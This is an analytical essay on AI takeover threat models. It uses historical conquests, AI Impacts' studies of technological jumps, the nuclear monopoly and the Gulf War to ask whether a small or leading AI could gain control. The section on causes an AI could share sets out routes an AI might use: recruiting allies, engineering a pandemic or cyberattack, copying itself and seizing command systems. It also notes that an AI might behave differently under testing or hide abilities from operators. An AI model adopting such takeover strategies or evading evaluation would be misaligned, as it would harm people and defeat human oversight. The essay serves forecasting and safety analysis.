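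The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak*, which argues, according to the publisher's summary at the London Review Bookshop, that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. He attributes their gains to disease in the Americas, deference towards strong states in Asia and Africa, and control of seas that those states had little interest in contesting. His article *Myths of military revolution* also emphasises local support. But Sharman is mainly attacking the theory that Europe won with the new gunpowder armies it had developed in its own wars, and he observes that the overseas expeditions did not use them. His criticism does not rule out that horses and iron, which were much older, were decisive in Mexico.

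The pattern across regions supports this combination of views. Europeans conquered large inland territories where people had no iron weapons or horses. Where their opponents had both, as in India, Persia and China, Europeans held only coastal forts and islands for two centuries or more.

Ships were probably the most important technology, because they kept bringing men. Cortés landed with about 500 men and lost at least 400 in the flight from the capital, yet he had about 900 for the siege, so at least 800 of the Spaniards who served under him must have arrived after the original landing. Many came with Narváez, seven more ships arrived in mid-1520, and another three arrived in early 1521. The number of horses rose from fifteen to more than eighty. Cortés could draw on a stream of adventurers attracted by reports of gold, although Spain did not send its army. Kokotajlo's thought experiment,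 in which 500 local warriors receive all of Cortés's equipment, leaves out these reinforcements. The warriors might have failed because nobody would have replaced their losses, even if they had been as cunning as the Europeans.

Townsend argues that the Spaniards' technological advantage also kept their allies loyal. Before the Tlaxcalans made peace, Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, and his men could attack from a distance towns that had no good way to strike back. In Cortés's account, allies who left after the Spanish defeat of June 1521 returned just after another ship brought powder and crossbows. The usual story is that they returned because Aztec priests had promised victory within eight days and been wrong. Cortés wrote his letters to impress the king, so his version is hardly conclusive, but both stories suggest that the allies were trying to judge who would win.

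### Captured rulers and borrowed experience

Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma a week after reaching the capital and then governed the empire through him for months. Townsend doubts this, because about 500 men who depended on the city for food could hardly have held its emperor without causing chaos, and witnesses described Moctezuma as a prisoner at some points and in charge at others. Cortés also had a legal motive for the claim, because the king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. The real arrest probably came in April 1520, when Narváez's arrival made Cortés desperate. Within about three months, the Aztecs had stopped obeying Moctezuma, he was dead, and the Spaniards were fleeing.

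Kidnapping the emperor worked much better in Peru than in Mexico, where it failed. Atahualpa's generals held back for months while he was Pizarro's prisoner, perhaps because he kept giving orders and expected to be freed. The Aztecs quickly chose a new emperor, while the Incas had just fought a war over who should rule, and many of them hated Atahualpa.

Kokotajlo credits such successes partly to experience. Restall's research suggests that kidnapping rulers was more a shared routine than a stroke of individual genius, since Spaniards had been seizing local leaders throughout the Caribbean. Information also travelled further among Europeans. The artist Albrecht Dürer saw Aztec treasures in Brussels in July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, while the Aztecs still had no settled name for the Spaniards.

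Moctezuma had watched the coast since the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and his messengers followed Cortés's march from town to town. Townsend thinks he let the Spaniards in because he knew that they won battles in the open, and because even a victory would have killed so many people so close to the capital that his subjects might have rebelled. If Townsend is right, Moctezuma understood the danger fairly well but could not risk a battle when he had the best chance of winning one.

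### Conquests that failed or took decades

The conquistadors had more failures than Kokotajlo acknowledges. In 1528 Narváez, whom Cortés had outmanoeuvred, led about 300 men into Florida with horses and steel weapons, and only four survived. Spanish expeditions to Yucatán began in 1527, and the Maya drove them out twice before the Spanish founded a lasting capital at Mérida in 1542. The last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests of Guatemala, fell in 1697. In southern Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land until the nineteenth century.

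Spain most easily conquered the most centralised societies. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals to capture and tribute systems that a new ruler could take over, and the Spaniards kept much of the Aztec administration in place under themselves and their allies. The Maya were divided among many small states and the Mapuche had no central government, so defeating one leader did not make the others submit. This partly defends Kokotajlo's argument, because he was writing about the two largest American empires, but it also limits the lesson to places where power is already concentrated.

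Even in Mexico and Peru, fighting continued for decades after the famous dates. Campaigns in and around the former Aztec empire went on for 26 years after 1521, with indigenous soldiers still outnumbering Spaniards. In Peru, the Spaniards put a young prince, Manco Inca, on the throne as their puppet. He escaped and in 1536 besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cusco with tens of thousands of soldiers, while his generals destroyed several columns sent to relieve them. The Spaniards survived with the help of indigenous allies. Manco withdrew to the mountains of Vilcabamba, where an independent Inca state lasted until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

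By then the Incas had learned to roll boulders onto cavalry in narrow valleys and to ride some captured horses. If they had had a few years to prepare before Cajamarca, the result might have been different, at least for a while. Townsend would probably answer that another expedition would have followed. Townsend holds both that the Spaniards came close to disaster several times in Mexico and that Europeans were bound to win eventually. The second claim is about a civilisation that could keep trying, so we cannot infer from it how likely any one small force was to succeed.

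The Portuguese did much worse against strong states. Chinese fleets defeated them off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, and the Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s with official permission and for an annual rent. They reached Japan in 1543, and traded and made converts there until the government expelled them in 1639. The next year they sent an embassy to ask for trade to resume, and the Japanese executed most of its members. Devereaux notes that China and Japan at times matched Europe militarily. The Portuguese were as experienced at seizing ports as anyone, but this helped them little against governments that were united, well armed and aware of what the Portuguese had done elsewhere.

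### Plassey

The conquest of Bengal shows that a small force could win without an epidemic or a large advantage in technology. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 with heavier artillery under Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah. But Clive had won over Mir Jafar, one of Siraj ud-Daulah's commanders, in a plot supported by powerful bankers, and Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting. The company lost a couple of dozen men. Mir Jafar became ruler, and the company received about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000.

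Of all these cases, Plassey is the closest to a coup. Clive only needed to persuade the commanders of most of the 50,000 opposing soldiers that they would be better off under another ruler. He also had the support of a fleet and a company that could send more troops. Even so, the company had to fight a larger battle at Buxar in 1764 before it could tax Bengal, and it took about another half-century to become the dominant power in India.

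| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean ports | Bengal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent epidemic | Yes, from 1520 | Probably | No | No |
| Local allies | Almost the whole army | Many, especially after 1532 | Some | Commanders and bankers |
| Gap in weapons | Very large | Very large | Mainly at sea | Small |
| Control of the ruler | Tried, and it failed | Decisive at first | Rarely important | Replaced him |
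| Reinforcement by sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Local help and reinforcement by sea appear in every column, but they did not guarantee a quick conquest, since the Spaniards had both in Yucatán and still needed decades. The comparison suggests that disease and a huge lead in weapons made conquest in the Americas faster and more complete but were not necessary everywhere.

### Which causes an AI could share

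Of the causes of these conquests, allies are the easiest to imagine in an AI takeover. Like Clive, an AI could offer money, advice or victory to people who already have soldiers, and its partners might misjudge its aims, as the Tlaxcalans misjudged Spain's. But Clive's partners knew roughly what a trading company was, and the Tlaxcalans had seen the Spaniards fight. People might be slower to trust an AI with no track record, or much quicker if they think of it as a tool that cannot want anything.

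Smallpox has a looser parallel in AI takeover. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemic and hardly understood it, whereas an AI would have to cause a disaster or wait for one. Barnett suggested that forecasters should study whether AI could engineer pandemics. An AI would be immune to a human virus, but it would lose the workers who run power stations and repair data centres, so starting a pandemic makes sense only if it can already manage without them. A cyberattack that cut officials off from one another would be closer to the political effect of smallpox in Mexico.

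An AI runs on its opponents' computers and starts with their technology, so it could not begin with a weapons advantage as large as the one the Spanish had in Mexico. Bengal and Malacca are therefore better comparisons than Mexico. An AI could gain such an advantage later by inventing things faster than people can, but that requires the rapid progress that Kokotajlo's argument was meant to avoid assuming.

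An AI's nearest equivalent to reinforcement by sea would be to copy itself. The copies would need chips, and most chips belong to companies and governments that can notice unusual use, whereas nobody in Mexico could stop a ship from leaving Cuba. The modern version of seizing a ruler would be to take over the accounts and command systems that leaders use to give orders. Moctezuma's fate suggests that this works only while people keep obeying orders they have reason to doubt.

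Of the causes of these conquests, experience is the hardest to apply to AI. An AI trained on human writing can draw on accounts of how Cortés, Pizarro and Clive took power, but so can the people who might oppose it. AI companies can also test their systems, read some of their internal activity and run them in simulations, whereas the Aztecs had no chance to examine the Spaniards before they landed. However, a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

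## How often technology has advanced in sudden jumps

An AI that starts with the same technology as its opponents can get far ahead of them only if progress is very fast, and past inventions offer some evidence about how often technology advances in sudden jumps. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, including Kokotajlo, spent several years looking for such jumps and published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

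### How the team counted

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have brought abrupt progress, many of them in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. For the promising ones, the team looked for a measure with a historical record, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving and calculated how many years early the new result had arrived.

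Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. If the measure had been growing by a steady percentage, the team extended that exponential curve rather than a straight line.

The team called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning a clear break from the earlier trend. When a record is sparse or noisy, a new point can lie a century ahead of the fitted line without being surprising. For book production, for example, the team had only one figure every 50 or 100 years. They measured four large jumps in that record but counted none as robust.

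Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Ten events produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the atomic bomb, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

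AI Impacts looked mainly where jumps seemed likely, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It found century-long jumps in 15 of 38 technologies, or 39 percent, but that figure is not an estimate of the rate among technologies in general.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives two further averages. A trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, and such jumps supplied about 14 percent of all progress. These figures are consistent because a jump covers a lot of ground in very little time. If a measure climbs from 0 to 100 over a thousand years and gains 14 points in a single year, a randomly chosen year has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the jump, but a randomly chosen level has a 14 percent chance of falling inside it. Forecasters of takeover care about the level at which AI becomes dangerous,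 so the second figure is closer to what they need, although the choice of cases probably inflates it too.

Nuño Sempere, who did his own study of technological jumps, estimated a 24 percent chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found that reasonable, but thought a huge jump just as AI reached human level was much less likely, well under 5 percent if his reasoning was sound. He argued that a jump at one specific point is less likely than a jump at any point, and that researchers have presumably found many of the easy improvements in more than 60 years of work on AI. Shah also said that nobody could point to anything in AI that should cause a jump, as new physics did for the atomic bomb. This reason is weaker than the others, because nobody could have pointed to the new physics in 1930 either.

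### Which measures jump

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
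| Other | Books produced per century | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where many people work directly on what they care about. Few people had much reason to fire a shell 25 miles into the air, for example, and the German gun that did so was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Six performance trends is a small sample, but if each had the same 39 percent chance of a jump equal to a century of progress as the trends in general, the chance that none of the six had one would be only about 1 in 20.

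A jump may also signal further rapid progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. The rate can also change without a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until jet-powered cars arrived, and then by 164 miles per hour each year, but no single record was ten years ahead of the overall trend.

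### The atomic bomb as a jump

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Explosive power had doubled twice in a thousand years, or about once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT takes about 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that pace.

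The jump also began a faster trend. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best weapons of 1960 were 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That is another ten doublings in 15 years. Grace also warns against confusing this jump with Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and Fermi's nuclear pile.

The bomb hardly looks like a jump when measured by cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that early atomic bombs cost about as much to make as conventional explosives of the same total power. Even with the cost of the Manhattan Project included, they were roughly competitive with firebombing cities during the war, and by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. A tenfold improvement in five years is fast, but it is much less than 7,000 years of progress.

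AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the cost of destruction may follow a smooth trend because people care more about it than about a bomb's weight. They therefore search harder for ways to reduce the cost, and make many small improvements. But weight also matters, because it determines whether one aircraft can destroy a city. The bomb's political effects came more from that ability than from any savings.

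Heavy spending might also explain the jump itself. Physicists only came to think a bomb was plausible in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 money on building one. Perhaps any explosive would have improved abruptly with that much investment. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the physics may have caused both the spending and the jump. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so a government gains little from spending a small sum each year until it has enough for a bomb. If AI has a similar threshold, a sudden rise in investment could be a sign that people expect to reach it.

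### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of August 1957, shows how a jump can come from steady progress. It cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts estimates that this increase in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic equaled roughly 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

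Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows the same kind of path as a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. On a flat Earth without air, a missile that uses the least energy needed to travel a distance *d* has a horizontal speed of √(*gd*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A short Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, so the missile would cross at about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation that set a record in 1945 crossed at 288 knots. A missile with a quarter of the necessary range would have travelled at about 3,500 knots, but it would not have set a record because it would have fallen into the sea before completing the crossing.

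Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s therefore had to beat the existing record by a huge margin. Grace argues that people could have foreseen this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone who followed both trends could have worked out that delivery times would fall sharply once a rocket had enough range. Someone who followed only the ocean-crossing record would have had no warning.

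The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a similar case. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But aircraft kept getting faster before they could fly that far, so the first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner.

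In other cases there was no underlying trend to watch. A theory published in 1957 seemed to show that no material could conduct electricity without resistance above about 30 kelvin. Researchers found a material that did so near that limit in 1986, and the next year they found another that did so above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. Trusting the best available theory would have made an observer more surprised by this jump than knowing nothing about the theory.

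Yudkowsky's example of an AI that waits until it can hide everything from its operators has the same structure as the missile case. The missile case suggests that operators might see such a change coming, but only if they can measure the hidden ability. An AI, unlike a rocket, might perform worse because someone is measuring it.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, completed in the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the growth in warship size was extended as an exponential curve, but 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if it was extended as a hyperbola.

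Like the feedback models that Ord examined, a hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date. The curve for warships reaches it in the late 1860s, so even a ship of unlimited size could have been only about a decade ahead of the trend.

The hyperbola fits the earlier record better. Relative to the exponential curve, the navy's own ships made 11 moderate jumps by one measure of size and six by another, none of which count as jumps relative to the hyperbola. But the hyperbola implied infinitely large ships within about ten years, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure that never filled its holds, and its owners sold it for laying telegraph cables.

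The choice of curve also affects arguments about AI. Explosive growth would continue a trend whose growth rate keeps rising, but it would break from an exponential one. Both curves may fit the earlier data fairly well, so whether a forecaster calls progress "continuous" may depend more on the curve they chose than on how surprised people would be.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what to measure

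In their 2021 exchange, Christiano said that AI would develop like computers, aircraft, trains, solar panels and almost everything else, and that Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible, and noted that the United States, which built it, already accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. He asked Yudkowsky for other examples of inventions with such an abrupt effect.

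Yudkowsky answered that the right graph could make even the bomb look ordinary, for instance a graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry. Cost estimates for early nuclear weapons largely support this. He thought that people who like smooth graphs can always find a few, and that after a surprise they can fit a new curve and say events were on trend all along. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, his view is that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, but not at the time.

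Christiano and Yudkowsky tested this on the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had been improving by about one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, each year since 1980. He first estimated that a later, stronger version of AlphaGo was five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that measuring in stones made progress look smoother than it was, and preferred Elo, the rating system used in chess. Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the later version was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. It had made 16 years' progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead. After adjusting for extra computing power and for ratings that exaggerated the gap, he settled on about ten years.

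A change of units had nearly doubled the answer and brought it to the threshold of what AI Impacts calls a moderate jump. Christiano did not think this weakened his case, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. He expects jumps when a neglected problem suddenly gets serious investment, and thinks AI as a whole will be too crowded for that by the time it matters. Yudkowsky replied that a crowded field can still contain a neglected line of research. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind's team built AlphaGo, but they spent hardly any of it on Go.

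Christiano wanted to settle such disagreements with predictions, and he and Yudkowsky found one in mathematics on which they differed. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies reached that standard in July 2025, OpenAI with a model it had not built specially for the contest.

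Both men had thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He had also said that the bet would be weak evidence about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had worked on the problem and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The result therefore counts against Christiano's forecast of AI more than against his theory of why jumps happen.

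### Smooth progress can still be fast

Kokotajlo thinks the argument about continuity concerns the wrong question. He accepts that jumps are unusual, but says forecasters should ask how much time will pass between unimpressive AI and dangerous AI. They need that answer before they can estimate whether the change will spread across the world economy or happen inside one project. He compares starting with economic trends to predicting greenhouse gas emissions from the temperature record, which reverses cause and effect.

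Astral Codex Ten gives an example that supports him, in which an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The growth is steady, but the AI looks useless for most of that time. Its IQ is 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven, so it goes from far below the average person to above nearly everyone in about two years.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. A ten-year jump requires a gain of about 10 percent in a technology that improves by 1 percent a year, but a gain of about 9,500-fold in one that improves 2.5-fold a year. AI could therefore become overwhelmingly powerful within a few years without making a jump that AI Impacts would count. AI Impacts found no such jump in either of the two AI trends it studied. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that changed the direction of AI research in 2012, was only a few years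 ahead of a very short trend. Chess ratings rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### Computing power and mathematics in 2026

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. By this measure, the supply of computing power is growing very fast, but recently at a steady rate.

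AI's progress in mathematics over the same period looks very different. In May 2026, ten months after the olympiad result, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). By July, another model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged it very unlikely that brute force would have found it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

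The Riemann proof clearly crossed a threshold. A conjecture is either proved or not, so an AI can get steadily better at mathematics for years without solving a famous problem, just as rockets improved for years without crossing the Atlantic. The 167 years that the problem stood open don't show how large a jump the proof was, because nobody had recorded how close mathematicians were getting.

It is harder to tell whether AI's ability also jumped. The successes came months apart and went from contest problems to research problems to the most famous problem of all, which suggests rapid improvement more than a single jump. But this took only sixteen months, during which quarterly sales of AI computing power would have risen about 3.4-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Either a moderate increase in computing power took AI past several thresholds, or its methods improved much faster than its hardware. Nobody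 has a long record of AI's scores on research mathematics problems of graded difficulty, so we can't calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate these gains represent.

Alpöge's account makes it less likely that the result came purely from a jump in the AI's own ability. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He and the AI crossed the threshold together, and the AI might have needed longer to cross it alone.

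The advance was also uneven. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that used a 2006 technique to raise a record for elliptic curves, an important kind of equation, from 29 to 32. In October, leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. If AI had acquired a general ability all at once, as Yudkowsky believes human ancestors did, it should have improved at every kind of research at about the same time. One likely reason it did not is that AI does best where a computer can score the answer, as with proofs, which a computer can check line by line. A computer can't check an attempt to seize power this way, and an AI that failed might not get a second attempt.

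## Whether a military or technical lead becomes lasting control

A country or company whose AI gets far ahead gains lasting power over others only if the others cannot hold out long enough to catch up. States have held huge leads in weapons or won wars in days, and small groups have often seized whole governments, so there are precedents for going from a lead to control.

### The American nuclear monopoly

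From July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, which was thousands of times more powerful than the same weight of ordinary explosive. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what the Americans might have done with their nuclear lead. They could have threatened to attack any country that tried to build a bomb, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured for a time, or they could have bargained for an international authority with sole control of nuclear weapons. The American government proposed something like the second option in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bostrom thinks people often hold back from seizing power because they dislike gambling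 with what they already have, feel bound by moral rules, and cannot be sure that their own side will stay united. He thinks an AI might not share these reasons, so he expects an AI with a decisive strategic advantage to be more likely than a human government to use it.

This reading assumes that the United States could have dominated the world, but its own officers doubted it. The country had, by official count, 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing war plan, which called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

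The monopoly was therefore probably not a decisive strategic advantage for most of the time it lasted. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and a similar committee might have reached a very different conclusion. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate. The Americans needed longer to build an overwhelming force than the Soviets needed to catch up. Whoever led in AI would likewise have to use that lead before rivals caught up.

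The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. A month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for it was mid-1953.

Spying was one reason the American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US leaders expected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord argues that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. He expects rival teams to stay close behind, so he rejects plans to leave safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive.

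Hatz also describes how the Baruch Plan failed. American support weakened as the Cold War began, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. One of the reviewed studies contrasts the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack. The contrast suggests that a temporary advantage is hard to turn into an agreed world order, because rivals can see what they would be giving up.

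AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* draws a more pessimistic lesson. The bomb gave the United States unmatched influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

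The differences between AI and the bomb support both sides of the argument. Critics cited by Hatz point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, and is hard for outsiders to detect. Theft could also be more damaging. Soviet spies obtained bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips and skill to run it. On the other hand, if AI can improve AI, the leader might move ahead much faster than the United States did after 1945, since a bomb cannot help design a better one.

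Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI and because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence. These are good reasons to use the analogy to think about policy. However, the analogy does not help much with forecasting whether a lead in AI would produce control, because that depends on the features in which AI and nuclear weapons differ.

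### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner prefers a later precedent, the Gulf War of 1991. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), uses the war to show what a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The US-led coalition barely matched that army in numbers but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, and says none of this technology was "godlike or unfathomable".

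He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a 25-year technological lead would take two and a half years to build. A six-month lead would amount to only five years of technology, and it would match the coalition's advantage only if progress were 50 times faster than usual.

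The argument also assumes that technology explains the result, which the military analyst Stephen Biddle disputes. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he rejects both the view that advanced weapons won the war more or less by themselves and the view that Iraq simply fought badly. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he attributes the coalition's extraordinarily low losses to a "synergistic interaction between skill and technology".

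Iraqi units made basic mistakes. Many tank crews hid behind mounds of loose sand, which marked their positions without stopping a shell, and commanders posted too few lookouts. Ashbrook's *Transformation* summarises Biddle's conclusion that coalition technology mainly made these errors more deadly, and so magnified the difference in skill. Better sights helped far more against tanks in badly prepared positions than they would have against tanks properly dug in. American Marines, who fought partly with tanks designed in the 1960s, also had very low losses.

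If Biddle is right, the casualty figures alone don't measure the value of a 25-year lead, because the same equipment might have won only with much heavier losses against a competent army. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons, since it would plan better than any human staff. This strengthens the analogy in one way, but the analogy still depends on the defender making mistakes like Iraq's, and a government that has spent years worrying about AI may prepare better than Iraq did.

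The coalition had also owned its best equipment for years. The main American tank entered service in 1980, and the stealth aircraft first flew in 1981. AI might speed up inventing a weapon far more than equipping an army with it.

The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and did not take control of Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for years. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, they reached Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency until American troops left in 2011.

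| War | Time to win | What the winner gained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against France, 1940 | Six weeks | Control of France, partly through a dependent government | The Allies drove Germany out in 1944 |
| Israel against Egypt, Jordan and Syria, 1967 | Six days | Territory from all three | All three governments survived |
| Iraq against Kuwait, 1990 | About two days | The whole country | The coalition drove Iraq out seven months later |
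| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | 100 hours on land, after five weeks of bombing | Kuwait's independence | Iraq's government survived |
| United States and allies against Iraq, 2003 | Three weeks to reach Baghdad | The whole country | Years of insurgency |

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is in some ways the best precedent in the table for a sudden takeover, since one country seized all of another almost overnight. More powerful outsiders then reversed it. Once someone had taken over the whole world, no outsiders would be left to do this, but they would first have to get through the period when some remained.

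### How often wars are short, and who wins them

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *How Does It End?* (2022) that about 26 percent of wars between states from 1946 to 2021 ended within a month and another 25 percent within a year. But many of these wars ended quickly because both sides accepted a limited result, so the share in which one side quickly conquered the other is much lower than 26 percent.

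The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) that single battles have rarely settled wars between major powers. Commanders keep planning for one quick victory, but the gradual exhaustion of one side's soldiers, money and industry usually decides the war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looked decisive, but Germany was still fighting Britain a year later, when it attacked the Soviet Union and failed to defeat it quickly.

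Nolan's argument is about opponents of roughly similar strength. It is a good reason to doubt that a small lead would end a war between the United States and China in weeks. It has less force against Aschenbrenner's prediction that the two sides would no longer be remotely similar in strength.

Large differences in strength do not guarantee victory. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side had roughly ten times the other's combined population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 30 percent of them. Its share of victories rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent after 1950.

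Arreguín-Toft attributes this mainly to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided a regular army, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time. An opponent with better AI might therefore have trouble if people refused to fight in the way that suited it best.

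These percentages probably overstate people's chances against an AI that wanted permanent control. In many of the wars, the weaker side won because the stronger one lost interest and withdrew, as France did in Algeria and the United States did in Vietnam. An AI seeking control of the world would have nowhere to withdraw to, and it might care about the outcome as much as its opponents did. Guerrillas also took advantage of their enemies' need for supplies, public support and local officials. Robots would still need supplies, but no government would have to explain their losses to voters.

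### Coups

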